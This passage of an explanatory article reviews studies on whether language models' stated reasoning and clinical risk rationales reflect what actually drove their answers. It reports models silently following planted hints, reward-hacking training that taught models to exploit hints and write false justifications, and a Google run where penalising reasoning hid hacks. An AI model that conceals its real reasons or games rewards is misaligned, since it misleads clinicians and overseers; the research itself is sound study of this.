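To test whether the written reasoning at least followed the evidence, the team edited the questions by changing a patient's age or sex, "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or "acute" to "chronic". In 72.9% of cases, the new reasoning didn't mention the change and the answer stayed the same. For example, when the team changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug.

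Keeping the same answer was usually reasonable. Two doctors reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. The evidence against the reasoning is therefore that it did not mention the change. Reasoning that still describes the original patient would not be explained by the model considering the new fact and omitting it because it made no difference. The result was not an artefact of matching exact words, since a language model that judged the texts by meaning put the rate at 74.3%. Of 75 answers that did change, both doctors judged ten to be harmful. In one of them, the model classed an apparent case of sepsis as non-urgent after a change to the patient's age or sex.

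The 72.9% comes from 11 fairly small models, with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, and may not apply to the models a hospital would buy. Xu and colleagues did not save the reasoning of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 for the edited questions. The rate also varied among the 11 models. It was 96% for BioMistral-7B, which wrote about 20 words of reasoning per question, 51% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length, and 26% for Meditron-7B. In about half of the cases, however, Meditron's answer changed although its text did not mention the edit, so its low rate does not indicate better reasoning.

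### Removing the evidence that the reasoning quotes

Outsiders often can't edit a commercial model's reasoning, so Afolabi and colleagues blanked out parts of the question instead. They asked ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions from the MedQA exam collection. Before each answer, the models had to list up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The team then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again.

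Blanking out a quotation changed the answer 10% to 12% of the time, depending on the model. The rescue rate (how often this turned a wrong answer into a right one) was higher than the damage rate (how often it turned a right answer into a wrong one) for all three models: 31% against 5% for ChatGPT, 14% against 11% for Claude, and 22% against 9% for Gemini. Afolabi and colleagues infer that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, and take this as likely, though not definitive, evidence that the models wrote their reasons after settling on their answers.

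This inference compares percentages of very different groups. The models had answered only 8, 14 and 11 questions wrongly, so a handful of questions determine each rescue rate. Multiplying the rates by the number of questions they apply to gives the average effect of a removal on all 100:

| Model | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.6 of 92 | 2.5 of 8 | −2 |
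| Claude 4.1 Opus | 9.5 of 86 | 2.0 of 14 | −8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.0 of 89 | 2.4 of 11 | −6 |

Removing the quoted evidence therefore did more harm than good in every model, and accuracy fell. (The paper's text gives a one-point drop for Claude, but its results table gives eight points, which agrees with these rates.) However, the difference between damage and rescue is statistically uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval excludes zero only for ChatGPT, and only narrowly.

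The figure of about 10% is more reliable, but the team never altered the model's written reasoning, so the figure doesn't show whether the model used it. The paper's example also shows that the evidence in an exam question can be highly redundant. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, and the answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. With "recurrent bacterial infections" blanked out, the next sentence still says he has been in hospital several times because of his bacterial infections, and his hair and blood cells also point to the syndrome.

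A regression could fail this test even though its explanation is exact. The invented 75-year-old in the previous section had a risk of 38%, with contributions from age, diabetes and raised creatinine. Suppose the software reported only "high risk" for anything above 10%. Resetting the age to its reference value lowers the risk to 27%, resetting the diabetes to 21%, and resetting the creatinine to 15%. The software still reports "high risk" each time, so by Afolabi and colleagues' measure none of the three factors would count as a cause, although together they account for the whole difference from the reference patient.

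Other features of the experiment could have made the 10% too high or too low. The team ran the models at their default settings, under which a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so some of the changes may be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-5 are reasoning models, which normally work through a question in hidden text before answering, so the steps they listed may have been a summary written to fit the requested format.

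### Planting a hint

Redundant evidence is less of a problem if the researchers add something to the prompt themselves. They ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a particular option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and they check whether the reasoning mentions it. A rationale that gives only medical reasons for the new answer omits that cause.

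Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this kind of test. In one version, they arranged the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and gave other reasons for choosing it.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported how often two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, used a hint and included it in their written reasoning. Some hints were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer. Others resembled a leak, such as a message that gave the answer and said the model had gained unauthorised access to the system. When the models used a hint, it appeared in Claude's reasoning 25% of the time on average and in R1's 39% of the time. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

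Reasoning that left out the hints was substantially longer on average than reasoning that mentioned them, which suggests that the models did not omit them for brevity. The models also tended to mention the hints less often on harder questions. Anthropic cautions that the set-up was contrived and used multiple-choice questions that the models could answer without written reasoning. A model may be less able to leave out what it relies on when a task requires written reasoning.

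When researchers repeated the test in 2026 on 30 models, all of them still followed some wrong hints, although the newer Claude models generally did so less often than the older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, but OpenAI shows only a summary of the models' reasoning, which might omit mentions that appear in the full text.

### Hints in medical questions

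*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a large medical version of the hint test, with 1,804 multiple-choice questions, most of them drawn from Chinese textbooks and licensing exams. Each question has a plain version and 14 versions with hints, because each of seven types of hint is used once to suggest each of two options. The hints include a user's suggestion, a supposed clinical guideline, a highlighted option and an answer that the model had supposedly given earlier. Seven models produced more than 189,000 responses. Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, and people checked a sample of its judgements.

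QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, acknowledged hints most often, up to 84% of the time, compared with about 20% to 30% for GPT-4o. The printed formula defines these figures as percentages of all hinted questions, but 84% makes sense only as a share of the answers that switched to the hint. On questions without hints, GPT-4o was the most accurate of the seven models, at 82.8%, and QwQ-32B the least, at 78.2%. Seven models are too few to prove that more accurate models acknowledge hints less often, but a hospital that chose by accuracy alone would have picked GPT-4o.

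The type of hint mattered too. Models acknowledged an "earlier answer" less than 10% of the time on average, although this hint seldom changed their answers. Similarly, if a hospital record contains last week's risk estimate, a model may stay close to it and cite only today's blood tests.

Afolabi and colleagues used a much blunter hint. They added a line to the same 100 MedQA questions stating that the correct answer was, for example, B. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the hinted option 80% of the time, ChatGPT 74% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell from 89% to 20% for Claude, from 91% to 26% for ChatGPT and from 87% to 13% for Gemini.

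Following the hint may be reasonable, since a user who says an answer is correct might have the answer key, and these models are trained to take instructions seriously. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to excuse. When the hint was wrong, Claude mentioned it in 51 of 100 responses, while ChatGPT and Gemini never did. Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned it. When the hint was correct, Claude changed its answer on 11 questions, but none of its 100 explanations mentioned the hint. A doctor reading them would have had no sign that those 11 answers came from the prompt rather than from the patient's symptoms.

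The count of mentions may be too low because the team used a program that searched for set phrases such as "based on the hint". It would have missed a mention worded as "the answer provided". Spot checks found no such errors, but the team still treats its rates as lower bounds. Counts made by a language model can vary with the model used. In the 2026 repeat of Anthropic's test, an older model found far fewer acknowledgements in DeepSeek R1's reasoning than a newer model did in the same texts.

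A third experiment by Afolabi and colleagues shows why a hint must influence a model's answers before its absence from the explanations means anything. Like Turpin and colleagues, they gave the models example questions whose correct answers were always in the same position, this time B. The models wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of questions. None of the explanations mentioned the position, but it had hardly any influence on the answers.

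The team also had five doctors and ten laypeople rate the models' replies to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The doctors rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. ChatGPT was one of the two models that never mentioned a hint, so the doctors' favourable ratings of its answers did not indicate how openly it explains them.

### Reasoning about intensive-care records

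Exam questions are short, and their writers have already selected the relevant facts. *Lightweight Language Models are Prone to Reasoning Errors* (Yadav, Maughan and Subbian, 2025) used a task closer to clinical work, based on US intensive-care records. Three small models had to sort patients into eight groups by which kinds of breathing support they had received and in what order. For example, one group started on a mask and later needed a ventilator.

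The team checked correct answers for two signs that the written steps had not produced them: unfaithful shortcuts, where the text reaches the right answer without a valid argument, and restoration errors, where a later step silently corrects a mistake. All three models produced both. When the prompt asked only for the final group, the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the three, contained unfaithful shortcuts in five responses and restoration errors in six, from samples of 100. Logical errors were more common, with 30 in a separate sample that included wrong answers. A typical error would be to conclude that a patient had received only invasive ventilation because nobody had intubated them, although invasive ventilation requires a tube.

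If an argument is invalid and its conclusion is still right, something other than the argument probably produced the conclusion. The prompts with the most detailed reasoning questions produced the most shortcuts and silent corrections, yet accuracy with these prompts remained good. This fits Xu and colleagues' finding that damaged reasoning hardly affects accuracy. However, this evidence depends on human readers' judgement of which steps are valid, and readers can mistake a clumsy sentence for an invalid step.

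Yadav and colleagues also added a hint, a line in which the user suggested a wrong group, and asked the model to indicate whether it had used the suggestion. The models almost never moved towards the suggested group, but their accuracy fell with most of the altered prompts. The hint seems to have distracted them. Checking whether the models acknowledged the hint would have revealed little here, because a model can hardly report that a sentence has made it generally less accurate.

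In all these experiments, the model answers with a letter or a category. A hint could have a partial effect on a risk estimate. If a surgeon's note puts the risk at 5%, a model that would otherwise have estimated 30% might write 18%, and its rationale could truthfully cite the patient's age and creatinine while omitting the note. Finding the omission would require running the same record without the note, preferably several times, since written numbers can vary by chance. Checking whether the cited factors are real would not reveal it.

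### When training changes the text

Whether a model mentions what influenced it also depends on its training. Anthropic trained Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems, on the theory that a model that needs its written reasoning will include more of its real reasons in it. The share of hints Claude mentioned at first rose by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. It then levelled off at 28% and 20% of hints, respectively, and much more training made no difference.

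In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. This imitates reward hacking, in which a model scores highly in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead. In Anthropic's illustration, a model is asked what increases the risk of cancer, is given a hint that the answer is fish, and argues at length that fish increases the risk.

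A training accident at Google made a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model the company released, in which a penalty for reward hacking also reached the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, so the penalty probably caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their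 reasoning.

Even after the penalty, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, far more than the models in Anthropic's experiment did. The run was small and did not involve medicine, but developers of clinical models could easily apply the same kind of pressure. If they train a model on doctors' ratings of its rationales, and the doctors give low marks to any rationale that cites the name of the ward or a colleague's guess, the model may learn to stop citing these things while its estimates continue to depend on them. The doctors would prefer the new rationales, but they would have lost their only warning that the estimate was based on something other than the patient's condition.

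## Do language models name the same risk factors as trained models?

One way to check a language model's reasons is to compare them with the factors that contribute most to the predictions of a conventional model trained on real patients' outcomes. If the language model gives high creatinine as a reason and creatinine also makes the largest contribution in a regression, a doctor may be reassured. Whether that reassurance is justified depends partly on how well the language model predicts, because two models that rank patients very differently can't be using the record in the same way.

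### How well language models predict

Early results were poor. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,500 records for each of two tasks: predicting which inpatients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and which emergency patients at a Boston hospital would need intensive care within 24 hours. Gradient-boosted trees, the family of models that includes XGBoost, scored AUCs of 0.85 and 0.89. GPT-4 scored 0.63 and 0.60, and GPT-3.5 did barely better than chance. Adding five other patients and their outcomes to the prompt, chosen for similarity where possible, raised GPT-4's AUC by only about 0.01 on each task. The trees had the advantage of being trained on other patients from the same hospital.

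Newer language models still trail a regression when the input is a table of codes and measurements. Wang, You and colleagues (2026), in *REACT-LLM*, tested 15 of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on seven outcomes in intensive-care patients. The records came from the same Boston hospital, whose public databases, MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, supply most research of this kind. Each record had 266 features, such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results. The six trained models included a logistic regression with default settings, which in the most widely used software library include a ridge penalty. The AUCs for four of the outcomes in MIMIC-III were:

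| Outcome | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.74 (DeepSeek-V3) |
| Sepsis | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.69 (Qwen3-235b) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.52 (Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

The regression had a higher AUC than every language model on all seven outcomes. On readmission, 13 of the 15 language models scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. These models may have given the sickest patients the highest risk. About a quarter of the patients died in hospital and so couldn't be readmitted, which means a model trained on these data could learn that very severe illness lowers the risk of readmission. A rationale that cited severe illness would then be plausible, and possibly faithful, but the estimate would be wrong. *Role-Specialized Mixture-of-Agents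 with Open-Weight LLMs for Clinical Prediction* (2026) also reports readmission AUCs of about 0.5 for all its methods, compared with a best AUC of 0.76 for death.

Language models do better with written notes than with tables. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested both in *ClinicRealm*. Using tables covering a whole hospital stay, GPT-5 identified which patients had died, with an AUC of 0.81, while the best conventional model trained on the full dataset scored 0.94. Using notes written in the first 24 hours after admission, GPT-5 predicted death with an AUC of 0.90 and DeepSeek-R1 with 0.91. GatorTron, an older medical language model that the team had fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.88. Each test set had only 200 patients, of whom 17 or 20 died, so the difference between 0.91 and 0.88 could easily be due to chance.

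A larger test on written notes gave a similar result. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, could predict death within 90 days from the discharge summaries of 5,666 patients with 11 types of cancer. Its AUC averaged 0.86. Logistic regressions trained on between 264 and 1,733 labelled summaries per cancer did about as well, although Qwen3-8B had seen no labelled cases. Its scores could rank patients, but a doctor could not have read them as probabilities. It predicted death for 36% of the patients, when only 16% died, and for 69% when the question was worded differently.

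Two studies disagree on whether language models predict better than other models when there are few patients to learn from. In *ClinicRealm*, GPT-4o with examples in its prompt scored 0.86 for predicting death from tabular data, while the best conventional model given ten training examples scored 0.80. *An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (2026) instead found that a language-model classifier did worse than TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on artificial tables. With synthetic patients added to its data, TabPFN had an AUC 0.10 higher than the classifier's when there were 50 real patients, and 0.04 higher when there were 350.

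Training on health records also improves prediction. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (2025), Jiang, Chen and colleagues trained Lang1, a family of language models with up to 7 billion parameters, on internet text and the records of NYU Langone Health in New York. On tasks from the health system's records, general-purpose models scored between 1.6 and 27 percentage points of AUC below smaller models trained and fine-tuned on clinical notes. *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) trains networks on sequences of coded events instead of text. At one large urban hospital, its best network had an AUC of 0.96 for death and 0.78 for readmission, compared with 0.88 and 0.73 for XGBoost. But these networks output only probabilities, so they give no written reasons to check.

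A hospital can also use a language model only to extract facts from notes, and use another model to make the prediction. *Machine Learning as a Multifaceted Tool in Glomerular Diseases*, a review, describes a system that combined extracted facts with numerical data to predict kidney injury after heart surgery. The system's AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.60 for a logistic regression. An AUC of 0.60 is very low for a regression, and the difference may come more from the information in the notes than from the type of model.

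### Ranking risk factors after a brain haemorrhage

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared risk factors as well as predictions. The task was to predict whether intensive care patients with bleeding within the brain would die in hospital, using 18 facts recorded on admission. These included the pupils' reaction to light, the use of drugs to raise blood pressure, and the eye, verbal and motor scores of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard measure of consciousness. The team had already trained an XGBoost model on 1,016 patients. In March 2026 they gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5.3 Instant, the records of another 435 patients, 86 of whom had died, and asked for each patient's probability of death. They repeated this with four prompts, which differed in whether they included example patients and whether they asked for step-by-step reasoning.

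| Model and prompt | AUC | Best threshold | Rank correlation with SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 | 0.16 | – |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 0.874 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| ChatGPT, examples | 0.861 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT, reasoning | 0.868 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| ChatGPT, examples and reasoning | 0.864 | 0.74 | 0.35 |

ChatGPT ranked the patients fairly well, but its risk estimates were far too high. In a well-calibrated model, the threshold that best balances missed deaths against false alarms lies near the overall death rate, which was 20% here. XGBoost's threshold was close to that at 0.16, while ChatGPT's ranged from 0.74 to 0.88.

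Kuo and colleagues did no formal calibration analysis and caution against treating the thresholds as direct evidence of poor calibration. But their other figures show that ChatGPT's estimates were too high on average. With the plain prompt, it gave about 54% of the patients a risk of at least 50%. Even if it had given everyone else a risk of zero, its average estimate would have been at least 27%, above the 20% who died. With examples in the prompt, that share rose from 54% to 69%. All the example patients had died, which may have pushed the estimates up.

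The team asked ChatGPT to rank the 18 variables by importance and give each a weight from 1 to 10. They ranked the same variables by the average size of their SHAP values in XGBoost, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.47.

With only 18 variables, these correlations are very imprecise. A measured value of 0.47 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to almost 0.8, so the differences between the prompts mean little. The prompt whose risk factors best matched XGBoost's had the lowest AUC, though this may not mean much.

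The clearest disagreement was over the motor score, which measures how well a patient can move on command or in response to pain. ChatGPT consistently ranked it among the more important variables, but it was near the bottom of the SHAP ranking. ChatGPT could still be right that the score matters clinically. The records also contained the eye and verbal scores and the muscle power of each limb, all of which probably overlap with the motor score. XGBoost may have taken the same information from those variables, so the motor score added little to its predictions.

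A more basic limit of the comparison is that ChatGPT ranked the variables once per prompt, for the task as a whole, and never explained an individual patient's estimate. Drugs to raise blood pressure were among the most influential variables in XGBoost overall, but a doctor whose patient isn't taking any needs to know what raised the estimate for that patient. Also, nothing connects the ranking to the 435 probabilities, and ChatGPT could have produced much the same ranking from general medical knowledge without seeing any patient records.

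### Repeating another model's reasons

Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know*, collected a language model's reasons for its predictions about individual patients. They used MIMIC-IV data to predict acute kidney injury, with roughly equal numbers of patients with and without it. Their XGBoost model was right for 82.3% of the 300 patients in the comparison. They asked the language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, for a yes-or-no prediction, its confidence from 0 to 1, and the five most important factors in order, including whether each raised or lowered the risk.

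The team tried four prompts. The first contained only the patient's record. The second added XGBoost's five largest SHAP values for that patient, with their sizes and directions. The third instead added four example patients with known outcomes, and the fourth added both the SHAP values and the examples.

To compare the two models' top-five lists, they defined an Attribution Disagreement Score:

score = 1 − τ

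Here τ (tau) is Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the number of pairs of factors that the two lists put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. The score is 0 if every pair is in the same order (τ = 1) and 2 if every pair is in the opposite order (τ = −1). A factor that appears in only one list counts as sixth in the other.

Because of that last rule, the score is high whenever the lists have few factors in common. Suppose they share only one factor, which is third in both. The language model's list then ranks each of its other four factors above each of XGBoost's other four, and XGBoost's list does the reverse. That makes 16 conflicting pairs, and the score comes to about 1.5, although the models don't disagree about the order of any shared factors. A score above 1 can therefore mean that the models named different factors, rather than that they ranked the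 same factors in opposite orders.

| Prompt | Correct predictions | Patients predicted to have kidney injury | Disagreement score | Same top factor | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 49.0% | 0 | 1.54 | 2% | 0.86 |
| Record and SHAP values | 52.0% | 13 | 0.88 | 38% | 0.86 |
| Record and examples | 68.3% | 82 | 1.40 | 1% | 0.94 |
| Record, SHAP values and examples | 75.3% | 113 | 0.38 | 82% | 0.94 |

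The published accuracy and F1 scores imply that Qwen, given only the record, answered "no kidney injury" for all 300 patients, although 153 of them had it. (F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that were correct.) Qwen still listed five factors for each patient. Those factors may have moved some internal probability up or down, but they can't explain differences between patients' answers, because all the answers were the same.

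When the prompt included the SHAP values, Qwen's lists became much more like XGBoost's. For factors on both lists, Qwen gave the same direction of effect as XGBoost 99.9% of the time. Yet its accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%, and it still answered "no" for 287 of the 300 patients. Dasula and colleagues call this "shallow adoption", meaning that the model repeats the supplied factors without adjusting its conclusion to match. A doctor who saw only the lists would have thought Qwen was now assessing patients much as XGBoost does.

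Giving Qwen examples raised its accuracy by 19 percentage points over giving it the record alone, but its lists of risk factors stayed almost as different from XGBoost's as before.

Accuracy and agreement were both highest when the prompt contained SHAP values and examples. However, if most of a patient's five largest SHAP values raise the predicted risk, XGBoost probably predicted kidney injury. Qwen may have learned from the examples to infer its answer from the supplied values. If so, the real reason for a high-risk answer would have been XGBoost's prediction, even if Qwen listed creatinine. Dasula and colleagues acknowledge this risk of leakage.

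Qwen's stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Its confidence averaged 0.86 with both prompts that lacked examples and 0.94 with both that had them, while its accuracy ranged from 49% to 75%. Its confidence also hardly differed between patients.

Qwen 2.5 7B is a small model from 2024. A hospital choosing a language model now would have far stronger ones available, which may use supplied SHAP values better and vary their confidence more. The study also covers only one task and 300 patients, and its authors describe it as work in progress. It does show that a model can start naming another model's factors with almost no change in its own predictions.

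### Why agreement is not faithfulness

A language model's rationale is faithful if the factors it states are the ones that influenced its estimate. Kuo et al. and Dasula et al. instead compared the stated factors with those that influenced the trained model's estimate. Neither team measured what influenced the language model's estimates, so their results can't show whether its stated reasons were faithful.

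A language model's stated reasons can be faithful even when they differ from a regression's. If one hospital's lasso relies on creatinine and another's on cystatin C, their explanations differ, although each describes its own model exactly. Likewise, a language model that names a long anaesthetic when the regression relies on creatinine may be correctly reporting what moved its estimate.

All four combinations of agreement and faithfulness are possible. Suppose a language model puts a patient's risk of kidney injury at 40%, and the patient's creatinine of 180 µmol/L contributes most to a regression's estimate. The language model may or may not name creatinine as a reason, and in either case creatinine may or may not have affected its estimate.

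| Same main factor as the regression? | Faithful? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The rationale blames the creatinine. Changing it to 80 in the record lowers the language model's estimate to 15%. |
| Yes | No | The rationale blames the creatinine. Changing it to 80 leaves the estimate at 40%, but deleting the name of the ward lowers it to 15%. |
| No | Yes | The rationale blames a six-hour anaesthetic, which the regression ignores. Changing six hours to one lowers the estimate to 15%. |
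| No | No | The rationale blames the patient's age. Making him 20 years younger changes nothing, but changing the creatinine to 80 lowers the estimate to 15%. |

In the last example, both models rely on creatinine, but the rationale omits it. A researcher who compared the rationale with the regression would wrongly conclude that the two models assess the patient differently. The example in which the rationale agrees with the regression but is unfaithful is more dangerous for a doctor. Because the regression seems to confirm the rationale, the doctor is more likely to override the estimate wrongly if the creatinine result turns out to be a mistake.

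Agreement with the regression could still be weak evidence that a language model's rationale is faithful. If the two models' estimates rise and fall together across many patients, they probably use much of the same information, so a rationale that names the regression's main factors is more likely to be right about the language model too. But those factors are often standard textbook ones, which a language model can name however it produced its estimate. Qwen gave 300 patients the same answer and still named risk factors for them. Agreement is therefore weak evidence when the rationale would probably have matched the regression even if it were unfaithful.

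A language model's estimate can also depend on inputs that a trained model never receives. Zhan and colleagues put five other patients' summaries and outcomes into the prompt before the patient's own and measured the effect on the answer. Even when they picked the five at random, so that the outcomes contained no information about the patient, Qwen3-8B gave a higher risk of death if more of the five had died. The effect was moderate. When the number of deaths among the examples was one standard deviation higher, the estimated log-odds of death were 0.17 standard deviations higher, after adjusting for the model's estimate without examples. A rationale could list the same factors as a regression but omit this influence, and comparing the two would not reveal the omission because the regression has no such input.

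Doctors' approval of a rationale has the same limitation as agreement with a trained model, but the errors they report raise the possibility that a factually wrong rationale is still faithful. In *ClinicRealm*, five clinicians rated the reasoning of the best language model for each task. In 28% of 60 false alarms, at least one of them found a factual error, such as a disease that the patient did not have. They found none in the 39 correct predictions they examined. A doctor cannot tell from the rationale alone whether the model misread the record and raised its estimate because of the disease, or reached a high estimate for another reason and added the disease to justify it. In the first case, the rationale was faithful and showed the doctor what had gone wrong.

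Comparing the two models can still help a hospital find estimates that are likely to be wrong. Dasula and colleagues trained another model to predict whether Qwen's answer was correct, using the differences between the two lists of factors and both models' confidence. The new scores separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for Qwen's own confidence, though some of that improvement may come from XGBoost's confidence and not from the disagreement over factors. Dasula and colleagues emphasise a weaker result, which is that the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 25 percentage points to 8. Qwen's stated confidence was about 94% and its accuracy was 68%, so replacing 94% with 68% for every patient would have closed the gap without identifying a single doubtful answer. The new scores also don't show whether Qwen's stated reasons produced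 its answer.

Wang and colleagues came closer to connecting a language model's stated factors with its own predictions. They asked language models to list the features they considered causes of each outcome, then to predict the outcome from those features alone. Gemini 2 Pro's average AUC over the seven outcomes in MIMIC-III was 0.656 with the features it listed and 0.657 with the full record of 266 features. It therefore got about as much useful information from its own list as from the full record. This doesn't show that it relied on the listed features when it had the full record. It might have used other features that carried the same information, and two sets of estimates can have the same AUC while differing for many individual patients.

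*GLoC-EHR* (2026) describes a model trained to cite events from a patient's record in its reasoning. The training takes into account whether the cited findings are in the record, because a model can give a correct answer and still cite invented findings. But a finding can be in the record and medically relevant without having affected the answer. The paper therefore defines a separate test, which involves changing the cited evidence and having the model generate its answer again.

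*Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage* includes a very small experiment of this type, which compares GPT-5's risk estimates for two invented patients with identical clinical data but different brain scans, one showing a small haemorrhage and the other a large one. GPT-5 gave the patient with the large haemorrhage a higher risk. If its rationale had named haemorrhage size, this result would have supported the rationale, whether or not a trained model relied on the same factor.

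## Do the factors a language model names move its own estimate?

GPT-5's estimates for the two invented patients show only that haemorrhage size affects its answer. Most rationales, however, present one or two factors as the main ones, and checking this means measuring how far each factor moves the estimate.

### How to measure an effective weight

Nobody can read a language model's weight for creatinine off a formula. But anyone who can send the model a patient's record can also change one entry, send the edited record as a separate request and compare the two estimates. The difference in log-odds is the entry's effective weight:

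effective weight = log-odds of the original estimate − log-odds of the estimate after the change

The regression put the risk of kidney injury at 38% for the invented 75-year-old with diabetes and a creatinine two standard deviations above the average. Suppose a language model also answers 38%, "mainly because of creatinine". If the creatinine in the record is changed to the average, it answers 36%. If the raised creatinine is restored and the diabetes removed, it answers 20%.

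| Record | Language model's estimate | Log-odds | Effective weight | Contribution in the regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 38% | −0.49 | – | – |
| Average creatinine | 36% | −0.58 | 0.09 | 1.2 |
| No diabetes | 20% | −1.39 | 0.90 | 0.8 |

The rationale fails because it names creatinine, but removing the diabetes moved the estimate ten times as far as correcting the creatinine. A doctor who learned that the creatinine result was a laboratory error would probably disregard the 38% estimate, although the model's estimate for the corrected record is 36%. Comparing the language model with the regression would not have revealed the problem, because both give the same risk and creatinine contributes most to the regression's estimate.

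The calculation uses log-odds because percentage points are misleading at low risks. Falls from 2% to 1% and from 50% to 49% are both one percentage point, but the first halves the risk while the second barely changes it. In log-odds, the falls are 0.70 and 0.04 respectively.

One request per record is rarely enough, since a model's written estimates can vary by chance. If their standard deviation is four percentage points, averaging 25 runs of each record leaves a standard error of about 1.1 points on the difference between two records. The 18-point effect of diabetes would then be clear, but the two-point effect of creatinine could still be zero. Rounding adds uncertainty, because a model that answers only in multiples of five may show no effect for a factor that matters a little, or may drop from 40% to 35% and make the effect look like 0.21 in log-odds.

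The edited record also has to go to the model as a new case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that asking the model which change would have altered its answer tests whether it can identify a realistic change, not whether the facts it cited support the answer it gave.

### When changing one entry is not enough

Many records contain the same information twice. For example, laboratories calculate the estimated filtration rate, a standard measure of kidney function, from creatinine. Researchers therefore need to change both values. If they make creatinine normal but leave a low filtration rate in the record, the model can still infer poor kidney function, and creatinine will seem unimportant.

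Changing one factor in a record can also produce a patient who couldn't exist. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a breast cancer record in which changing only the age produced a woman in her thirties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to such a record may reveal little about how it estimates risk for real patients.

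Finally, a factor's effect can depend on the other factors. Suppose the invented patient's estimate falls to 8% if creatinine is average and diabetes is absent. Raised creatinine then has an effective weight of 1.06 without diabetes and 0.09 with it. Averaging over the two orders in which the factors can be introduced, as SHAP does, gives 0.57 for creatinine and 1.38 for diabetes. The rationale would still be wrong about the main factor, but creatinine would no longer look negligible.

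*Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of averaging to language models. Its method, PRISM, gives the model two descriptions of a patient. Both contain the same random selection of the patient's facts, but only one includes the factor being tested, such as an age of 79. The model estimates both risks in the same answer. PRISM repeats this with other random selections and averages the differences in log-odds. Marking the missing facts as "unknown" can itself raise the estimate, so one version fills the gaps with a reference patient's values, such as an age of 40.

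PRISM then adds all the contributions to a baseline and converts the total into a new risk estimate, which was 61% in an example about stroke. The contributions account exactly for this new estimate, as a regression's do, but not necessarily for the risk the model writes when asked directly. A hospital that wants dependable reasons from PRISM therefore has to use the new estimate instead of the direct one. This may be an improvement, since Nan and colleagues found that the new estimates predicted outcomes better. However, PRISM is less suited to checking a rationale, because asking about both versions of a patient in one prompt shows the model which fact is being tested and could exaggerate that fact's effect.

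### Effective weights for pre-eclampsia

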